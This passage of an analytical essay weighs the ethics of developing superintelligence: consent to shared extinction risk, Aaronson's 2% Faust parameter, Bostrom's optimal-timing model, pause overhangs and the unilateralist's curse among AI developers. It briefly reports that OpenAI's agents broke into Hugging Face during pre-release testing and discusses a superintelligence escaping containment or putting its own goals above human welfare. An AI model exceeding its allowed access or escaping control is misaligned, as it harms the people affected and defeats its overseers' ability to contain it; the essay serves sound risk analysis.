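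A shared danger therefore weakens the complaint of unfair distribution but doesn't remove it, because people have different amounts to gain and lose. A 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected life of a ten-year-old with 70 years ahead by more than eight months. It reduces that of an 80-year-old with eight years left by about one month, and the 80-year-old may badly want a drug that AI could help discover. A contractualist has to satisfy whoever has the strongest objection, so showing that the average person would gain isn't enough.

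Some philosophers ask instead what people *would* agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected welfare. With a shared extinction risk, ignorance of one's place adds little, because everyone is already in nearly the same place. The two views differ here in how cautious they take people to be, since people as cautious as Rawls supposed would refuse any gamble with extinction, while people who reasoned as Harsanyi did would accept one at good enough odds. Hansson doubts that everyone would settle on a single rule, so hypothetical agreement doesn't solve the problem of real disagreement.

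In the taxi example, the driver and passengers face the same risk of death, and each would save the same five minutes. The driver would still wrong the passengers by jumping without asking them. AI executives share the danger of extinction too, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for everyone else.

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson answers the question of who gave AI companies the right by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet. His point is fair for ordinary upheavals, since societies have rarely asked everyone's permission for a new technology. But none of his examples threatened to kill everyone, and even Aaronson would set a limit for a technology that did.

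### The Faust parameter

Aaronson published that limit, the 2% Faust parameter, in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He originally asked what probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what preceded the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He admitted that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02".

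Häggström reports that Aaronson accepted a 2% risk because AI might protect humanity from other dangers, which is closer to the argument in Aaronson's follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. There Aaronson explained that 2% had been the risk he would accept, not a forecast. He then put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". By his own numbers, the risk was already the highest he would accept. In a later post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, and that the least he could do was "update".

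Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for answers to deep questions. The 2% is also only one man's parameter. Other people's may be zero or 10%, and all of them have to live with the same risk. Using the lowest parameter would again give the most cautious person on Earth a veto, while using the average would make cautious people bear more risk than they would accept.

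Häggström warns against accepting a 2% risk for each new model separately because the risks accumulate. If the releases are independent, humanity has a 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% chance of surviving two, and the chance of a catastrophe after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th release and reaches 87% at the 100th. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

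The releases are probably not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from engineering. If each of three valves in a factory hall has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. With AI, however, it takes only one release to cause a catastrophe, so a common cause can make the total risk smaller than it would be if the releases were independent.

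Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current way of building AI is unsafe, and that if it is, each release has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, it is perfectly safe. The first release then carries a 2% risk, as before, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many releases follow. Each harmless release is also evidence that the method is safe, so after ten of them the risk from the eleventh is only about 0.24%.

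That example works because the risk falls after each success. If the risk is still 2% each time a company decides, given everything learned from earlier releases, the total risk after 35 releases is 50.7%, whether or not the releases share a common cause. Successes should reduce the estimated risk of a similar model, but they are much weaker evidence about a far more capable one, just as a driver who has jumped ten narrow gaps has learned little about jumping a wide one. Häggström's arithmetic is a good argument against letting companies treat 2% as acceptable for each new model, even though it is a poor forecast.

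### What if the risk is negligible?

The case against the developers depends on the risk being more than negligible. Häggström says that a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would hardly be worth worrying about, but he puts the actual risk well into double-digit percentages. When a reader asked where those figures came from, he replied that the problem is too complicated for an exact calculation. He thinks the situation as a whole suggests that extinction is the default outcome if somebody builds superintelligence in the near future.

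His argument has three steps. A machine could be far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world; someone could build one fairly soon; and unless its builders align it with human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Someone who gave each step an even chance, assuming the previous ones, would put the chance of such a machine at 12.5%. To reach one in a million, a doubter would have to give each step about 1%. Being unsure about the argument therefore does not make the risk negligible.

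Doubters can attack the last step, which relies partly on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. If so, a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would happen easily. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he observes that the more moral side in the Second World War attracted most of the best scientists. He also doesn't see ChatGPT pursuing any single goal at all costs.

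This is some reason for hope, but the evidence comes mainly from humans, who can feel sympathy before they study philosophy. An AI system might master moral philosophy without caring about it. Even with these doubts, Aaronson arrived at about 2%, which is far from negligible.

Others question the whole chain of reasoning. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the tacit assumptions behind claims that AI threatens human existence. Doubters are right that multiplying guesses can produce a figure that looks more precise than it is, such as the 12.5% above. But AI could be dangerous even if it never went rogue. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create.

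If neither side can establish the probability, much depends on who has to prove their case. In science, whoever claims that an effect exists must prove it. Airlines can't wait for such proof when they suspect an engine defect because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is better to delay a sound aircraft than to fly a faulty one. Similarly, Hansson would normally say he knows that a revolver he has carefully checked is empty, but he would still object if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. The same reasoning supports Häggström's demand for proof from developers before they deploy a model.

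The *precautionary principle* in European law requires a scientifically reasonable suspicion of danger, though not proof, so nobody can stop a technology just by inventing a frightening story about it. In 2023 Aaronson wrote of AI that "the alien hasn't drawn a weapon yet". That is harder to say after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although nobody died. Together with the fears of many AI researchers, the attack is enough for a reasonable suspicion and so justifies asking developers for evidence, though it doesn't show that the risk is 10%, or even 2%.

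The doubters' best reply is that developers may be unable to provide the evidence. If no set of tests can show that a powerful model is safe, putting the burden on developers amounts to a ban, and a ban harms people too. Aaronson compares such a ban to the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s, whose supporters were sure they were protecting the world but, in his view, drove it towards fossil fuels and climate change. If that campaign was a mistake, people survived to correct it, which they could not do after extinction. But a ban would also put people at risk without asking them, including patients with diseases that a delayed AI system could have cured.

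## What does it cost people if the technology is delayed?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could cure both, it could prevent most of the roughly 62 million deaths that would occur during a one-year delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her at once, but without it her risk keeps accumulating until she dies anyway. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use, because anyone can survive roulette by declining to play.

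Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should want it soonest, because they have less to lose and less time to wait for the risk to fall. That is true only if they would get the treatments, and he leaves aside most questions about who would control the gains.

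A ban stops others from helping people who are ill, so it can't be defended just by saying that failing to cure people isn't the same as killing them. Drug regulators also block help when they withhold new drugs until trials show that they work, and some patients die waiting. Regulators can let dying patients try an unapproved drug at their own risk, but nobody could make that exception for superintelligence, because a system built to save the dying would endanger everyone else.

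### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as *(1 − x) × 1,400* is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

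Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Call the yearly death rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after it, the present risk of extinction *p₀*, and the rate at which research reduces that risk *r*. The best time to wait is

*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

or zero if this comes out negative. Waiting pays for as long as another year of research would save more people from extinction than die of other causes in the meantime. The results for a range of risks are:

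| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

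Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves little, and if it progresses rapidly, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom tests other assumptions, which change the best delay but not the overall pattern. If launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that chance falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount future years by 3% annually. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If people are averse to gambling with their lives as well, the best delay is 1.1 years, when the launch would still have a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

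Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate matters more than these refinements. He sets the rate at 2.5% a year so that people live another 40 years on average. Among 8.2 billion people this would mean 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million, or about 0.75% of the population. Most people die late in life, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his model implies. Using the actual death rate in his formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people waiting would grow older. Launching at once is still best if the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, but if the risk is 20%, most of the case for hurrying disappears.

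In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time until superintelligence is technically possible from any pause before people deploy it. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In his example, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months and at 25% a year for the next year, which would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. He therefore favours a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment.

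Those rates are assumptions, and a late pause is safe only if developers can contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during pre-release testing. If a system capable of causing extinction escaped in the same way, the pause would be useless.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent and that few people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that a surgical patient still makes the final decision and that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice whoever makes it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but nobody could refuse the risk from superintelligence the way a patient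 can refuse surgery.

### What must a year's delay achieve?

Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths, which is an extreme assumption. Delaying it by a year would then mean 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. Lowering the chance of extinction by *d* would save *d* × 8.2 billion lives on average, so the delay breaks even when *d* is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.75 percentage points. For living people, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it reduced it only to 9.5%.

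The break-even falls a little if the launch might fail. With a 20% risk of extinction, it is 0.6 points, because launching now would save only 80% of the people who would otherwise die during the year.

The break-even falls much further if AI can't end death. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths, and the break-even would be about 0.075 percentage points. Even that figure gives postponing a patient's death the same weight as preventing a death in an extinction. If each patient gained ten years of life and extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the break-even would be about 0.02 points. A moratorium on frontier AI could also exempt specialised medical systems, in which case only the deaths that require more powerful AI to prevent would count against it.

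Counting future generations changes the answer most. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of the lives that extinction would. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as one in a billion.

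| Who counts, and what superintelligence would do | Break-even for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Living people; it ends all deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| Living people; it ends all deaths, but launching it carries a 20% risk | 0.6 points |
| Living people; it prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| Living people and one future generation of the same size; it ends all deaths | 0.38 points |
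| All the people who could ever live, on Bostrom's 2003 estimate | 0.0000001 points |

Bostrom's two papers are consistent. In 2003 he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the chance that those people die of old age first. In 2026 he claims only that this view deserves some weight, not that it is right overall. A commenter on the newer paper objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but few people would call extinction harmless as long as everyone alive had a pleasant life first, and giving future people even modest weight makes a delay much easier to justify.

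Under the extreme assumption, people who think the risk is small have more reason to hurry. To lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points, a year's delay would need to remove only about a thirty-third of it at Amodei's 25%, but more than a third at Aaronson's 2%. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and the case for delay depends on that number at least as much as on p(doom). If developers stopped training for a year but nobody did better safety work, people would die because of the delay and the technology would be no safer.

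Other dangers raise the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay. If every year without superintelligence carried a 0.1% chance of extinction from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay would have to reduce the AI risk by roughly another 0.1 percentage points to break even. These dangers matter even to someone who cares mainly about future generations, who would otherwise accept almost any delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed such dangers against the risk of launching and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few per cent.

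But superintelligence might increase those dangers by speeding up the discovery of what *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Without some reason to expect superintelligence to produce defences first, the other dangers could be as much a reason for delay as against it.

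### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Many opponents of a pause think it would make AI more dangerous by creating an *overhang*. If a ban stopped developers from training larger models while chips kept improving, they could use all the extra computing power as soon as the ban ended. For example, if the computing power available for a training run doubled every year, developers could train a model with 16 times as much after a four-year ban. They would skip the intermediate models that researchers might have learned from.

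Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for similar jumps after a pause in other technologies and found no clear case. The closest was a partial, short-lived jump in land speed records. This is weak evidence about AI, because countries have rarely halted a technology while its ingredients kept improving, but it does put the burden of proof on those who treat a jump as inevitable.

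The computing power also takes time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives examples of very large data centres that take two to five years to build, and estimates about two years for a significant upgrade to a chip factory. A six-month pause would therefore add little computing power beyond what projects already under way would supply. A long pause could add much more, unless investors stopped paying for data centres they weren't allowed to use fully.

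AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a restriction would end suddenly or lift gradually. This is probably the most important question, because a regulator could prevent most of the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Better algorithms would be harder to control this way, since researchers can keep discovering them without large training runs. The overhang is a good objection to a long ban that might collapse suddenly, but a much weaker one to a short pause with a planned exit.

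*AI pause will likely backfire* adds that a pause would harm safety research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. If the pause began at the end of 2026, researchers would have far more capable systems to study, but they would still lack the one they most needed to understand. If Bostrom is right that research advances fastest once that system exists, a one-year pause now achieves less than a one-year pause later. But waiting makes it easier to miss the chance to pause, because developers may not recognise the last safe moment to stop.

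### What if the ban never ended?

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. He compares launching to getting into cold water, which a swimmer may keep putting off even though she wants to swim. The people in charge could also change, and if each new group is fairly young and healthy, it will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end the delays, so he worries most about cases where a single state or international body controls the timing.

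How bad a permanent ban would be depends on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. On Bostrom's assumptions, the average person would lose 1,400 years of life to extinction and 1,360 to a permanent ban. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a permanent ban by slightly more than five points. If superintelligence would instead extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the average person would lose 60 years to extinction and only 20 to a ban. The same pause would then be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of a permanent ban by at least 15 points.

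Few prominent advocates of a ban want it to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that humanity should build superintelligence someday. But their intentions wouldn't bind whoever runs the treaty in 50 years. A moratorium that expired unless governments renewed it wouldn't continue through inertia alone, but it might expire before anyone had made the technology safe.

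Enforcing a worldwide ban could concentrate power. A government that could stop all advanced AI work might use the surveillance this requires against its opponents, and the states that policed the ban might keep the most advanced systems for themselves. Bostrom also warns that an exemption for national security would move the work into military programmes with less public oversight. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn accepted that stabilising a dangerous world might mean centralising control of a technology or monitoring everyone who could misuse it.

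States already restrict nuclear material without a world government. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so a ban on very large training runs needn't involve watching private computers. But if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with less computing power, inspectors would have to watch more and more people, so a long ban threatens liberty more than a short one. Going ahead could also concentrate power, since the owner of an obedient superintelligence would probably have far more power than an inspector of data centres.

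### Can a delay always be undone?

Supporters of delay often argue that a mistaken pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed. If safety research goes well or the risk turns out to be tiny, people can lift the moratorium and build the system a few years late. This is a good reason to wait and learn more before launching, even when the best estimate slightly favours going ahead.

How long a delay is worth accepting for the chance to reconsider depends on what people could learn in the meantime. If nothing they learned could change the decision, that chance would be worthless. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, and one with a 10% chance would pass nine times out of ten, so a single result would hardly distinguish them. Repeated tests still help in his model,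 because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

The asymmetry between reversible delay and irreversible extinction also holds for humanity as a whole but not for every person. Someone with a year to live would die before a five-year moratorium ended. If superintelligence would have cured her, the delay would be as final for her as extinction. She may still prefer delay for her grandchildren's sake, but its supporters can't tell her that it is reversible. They have to argue that the lives it protects outweigh hers, which is what the break-even calculation tests.

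For humanity, the asymmetry fails if a ban can't be lifted, or if another catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented happens during the delay. It is also weaker if the pause ends in a sudden jump, because people would face the original choice again under worse conditions. A delay of a few years with a workable way to end it avoids most of these problems, though the technology would still come too late for some people who are dying now.

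## Why do independent, well-meaning actors go ahead too often?

Whether a delay does more good than harm depends on quantities nobody has measured, so careful people with good intentions will reach different answers. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) defines a *unilateralist situation* as one in which any single member of a group can carry out, or block, an act that affects all of them. If the members each rely on their own judgement, harmful acts will happen too often, even though every member wants only the common good. The paper calls this tendency the *unilateralist's curse*.

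Their clearest example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-19th century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the governments with the weapon were keeping secret. The magazine's staff had pieced the mechanism together themselves. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but they believed secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small security elite. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

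These stories show that one person can decide for everyone, but they're poor evidence that this happens too often, because nobody knows how many other landowners considered importing rabbits and decided against it. The argument for the curse comes from a model instead.

### The most optimistic of five

Suppose *N* actors are each considering the same act. Its true value to the world is V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each actor estimates this value with a random error *d*, and goes ahead if the estimate, V* + *d*, is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be negative as positive.

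If V* is negative, an actor holds back as long as the error is no bigger than −V*. Call the probability of that F(−V*). All *N* actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose an act's true value, V*, is −1 and actors' errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead only if their error is above +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four, 57.8% with five and 96.8% with 20. Bostrom and his co-authors say that the chance with four actors is above 50%.

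None of these people is reckless, and the typical member of the group judges the act correctly, but the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. Among five actors, the largest error averages +1.16, so the most optimistic estimate of an act worth −1 averages about +0.16.

The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the *winner's curse*. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field worth the same to each of them. Each estimates how much oil the field holds, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. More bidders make this worse. The main difference is that a unilateralist may harm everyone while trying to help them, whereas the winning bidder wanted a bargain and loses its own money.

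The strength of the curse depends on how bad the act is compared with the errors people make in judging it. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 84.2% if the act is worth −0.5, but only 10.9% if it is worth −2. The curse therefore mostly affects acts whose harm is no larger than the usual disagreement over them. When an act is so harmful that nearly everyone can see it, even the most optimistic actor will probably recognise the harm.

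### Any one, most or all

As more people judge independently, their highest estimate becomes less reliable, but their middle one becomes more reliable. According to *Condorcet's jury theorem*, published in 1785, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. Five people voting by majority approve the act worth −1 only if at least three of them make an error above +1. That happens 3.1% of the time, compared with 15.9% for one person deciding alone.

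Requiring all five to agree cuts the figure to 0.01%, which looks better still. But some acts are good, and a rule that stops nearly every harmful act also stops many of those. For an act worth +1, the percentages change places:

| Rule for five actors | A harmful act (−1) goes ahead | A good act (+1) fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| A majority must agree | 3.1% | 3.1% |
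| All must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A lone objector therefore suffers from the same curse as a lone enthusiast. When a decision must be unanimous, the most pessimistic member decides, and that member has probably underestimated the act's value. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Some vetoes serve a country's own interests, but others may reflect an honest and unusually pessimistic estimate of a resolution's effects.

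Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this weakness, and so does any pause that works only if every developer joins. If the five best-known Western developers of frontier AI each judged separately whether to join a pause worth +1 to the world, at least one would wrongly refuse, and so wrongly decide to build, 57.8% of the time.

Majority voting looks best in the table because both kinds of mistake have equal weight there. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, then at these error rates unanimity does better than a majority once wrongly going ahead is about 18 times as bad as wrongly holding back. Extinction would easily be that much worse than wrongly blocking a good proposal for a year. It might not be that much worse than blocking one permanently, which on Bostrom's figures would deprive living people of nearly as many years of life as extinction would.

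### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity* and suggest several ways to follow it. Under this principle, people in a unilateralist situation who want to serve the common good should act alone or block alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse.

The most obvious remedy is to talk. If the five actors pooled their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, they would approve the act worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. This is better than a majority vote because an average also takes into account how strongly each person leans. *Making Consensus Tractable* (2010) models a group of perfectly rational people who each hold an independent piece of evidence and must all agree. They always reach agreement, and the chance that they agree on the wrong decision falls exponentially as the group grows. Requiring unanimity can therefore work far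 better when people discuss the decision first than when they make up their minds separately.

In practice, discussion may not end disagreement. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. But AI researchers start from very different assumptions about what intelligent machines will want, and they still disagree after years of argument. The actors may also not know who else is in the group. Sometimes they can't share their evidence because the evidence itself is dangerous. In a hypothetical case from Bostrom and his co-authors, scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish.

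Actors who can't communicate can still be more cautious. A bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than their estimate of an item's value, and an actor who understands the unilateralist's curse can act only if their estimate is well above zero. The right threshold depends on the assumptions. If proposals are worth zero on average, and their true values vary as widely as the errors in the estimates, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero. With four, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

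If each of four actors goes ahead only when their estimate is above 1, the chance that at least one of them does the act worth −1 drops from 49.9% to 8.8%. But they also miss an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen if each acted on any positive estimate. To set the threshold, each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people will often manage the calculation.

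*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a forum post that applies results from game theory, argues that the curse affects only people who fail to think it through. Suppose that each of five scientists has a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a risky paper would do good, and that good and bad papers are equally common. If one scientist thinks the paper would do good, her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If everyone follows their own judgement, that silence means all four judged against the paper. Taking all five judgements together, the chance that it would do good is only 3.6%, so she should stay silent too.

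But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever they think, she can learn nothing about the paper from their silence and must again rely on her own judgement. To avoid this, each scientist who likes the paper can publish it with some probability, which is about 15% when there are 15 scientists. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgement. A majority vote would get it wrong 1.7% of the time.

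The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify unilateral action, because even perfectly rational actors do far worse alone than by voting. They also need to share the same goals. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012), Stuart Armstrong proved that if identical actors with identical values all follow the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it. An actor who values the outcome differently may well have a reason to depart.

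The remaining remedy is to let someone else decide. Bostrom and his co-authors call this "comply in action, defy in thought", because people can keep their own opinion as long as they don't act on it alone. Choosing almost any one person in advance to decide would help. If the tallest of the five always decided, the chance of carrying out the act worth −1 would drop from 57.8% to 15.9%, the same as for a single judge. But nobody would accept that rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment.

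Deferring to laws and customs is more realistic. After two studies that some people thought could help make bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice. A journal that rejected such a paper could then expect the others to look at it carefully too. Laws work the same way within a country, but the problem can recur between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an act will be the one that permits it.

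If no suitable institution exists, the actors can set one up, as biologists did when they paused genetic engineering experiments in 1974, or hold a vote. If they can't do either, each can imagine how a vote would go and obey the result. This works only if the optimists realise that they are more optimistic than the others. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so imagining a vote reduces the curse but doesn't remove it.

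### Would more conformity have made history better?

Bostrom and his co-authors admit that their principle does badly when they "backtest" it on past cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people cleared to read the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also considered Galileo in an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). They called it embarrassing that, on a simple reading of the principle, he should have obeyed the Church.

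"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several replies to the Ellsberg example. One is that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public, who might have wanted to read the Pentagon Papers. This is a little too convenient, since a leaker can usually imagine some group that would agree. Another is that people remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, which is plausible but hard to check.

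A better reply is that the curse may have usefully offset the many pressures to conform in past societies. If scholars deferred too much to the Church, a bias towards acting alone moved them closer to the right amount of deference. This would fit both the model and the history, but it also means that removing the curse helps only where pressures to conform are weak. The 2013 version compares removing just one of the two biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

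The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Thousands of inventors went ahead against advice, with mostly good results, but their bets weren't independent. Together they may have amounted to one large bet that science is beneficial, which could pay off even if it was unwise. This matters more for AI than for Galileo, because a long run of good results from inventions that couldn't have killed everyone is little evidence about one that could.

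The forum post *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* gives more weight to the historical record than Bostrom and his co-authors do. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to get doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, prison and torture, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress in most fields. It also argues that anyone who wants to stop an act should give specific reasons why it would do harm. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the principle would require.

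Some of the post's examples aren't cases of the curse. The slaveholders and Nazis who opposed Tubman and Schindler weren't making honest errors about the common good, so the model gives no reason to defer to them. Semmelweis is a better example, but doctors who tried his advice could have stopped if it had failed. The post's argument is strong for acts like his, where a mistake is small or easy to undo, and most of what people do is like that.

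The post also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, on the grounds that everyone there already understands the harms and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. Neither is true of frontier AI. Experts disagree about whether the main harm is even possible, and several of the people building the systems say they are doing it for humanity's benefit. The post is right that a warning about the curse can't replace an argument about the act, because the model shows how much to discount a favourable estimate but somebody still has to make the estimate.

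Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters. He thinks institutions have often already dealt with the problem. A researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but might also have side effects, should pass it on, because later trials exist to find the dangers. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, because the market weeds out the failures. One overconfident founder does little harm, and society benefits when many such founders try.

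He thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. A later trial would not catch a developer's mistake if the system had already escaped.

People also have little data on rare disasters, so their estimates depend on theories and vary more. Doubling the size of the errors in the five-actor case raises the chance that somebody carries out the act worth −1 from 57.8% to 84.2%. The curse can apply even when an act risks extinction, because people disagree so widely about how likely extinction is that their errors in valuing the act can be as large as the stakes.

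### How well do AI developers fit the model?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI development may suffer from the unilateralist's curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". However, the least cautious actor may not be the most optimistic one. In the model, everyone is equally cautious, and the harm comes only from honest error. Real developers differ in both caution and optimism, and they also depart from the model's other assumptions.

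The actors' errors are probably correlated. They read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and train their models in similar ways, so they may all miss the same danger. A reader's comment under *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* gives an extreme case, in which 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru. Treating them as a majority would count the guru's judgement many times.

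Shared errors make the curse weaker, but they also make voting less useful. The table shows how often five actors would approve the act worth −1, depending on how much of their error they have in common:

| Rule for five actors | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| A majority must agree | 3.1% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
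| All must agree | 0.01% | 1.5% | 15.9% |

If all five developers made exactly the same error, it wouldn't matter which rule they used. Developers who think alike would need judges from outside the industry more than a vote among themselves.

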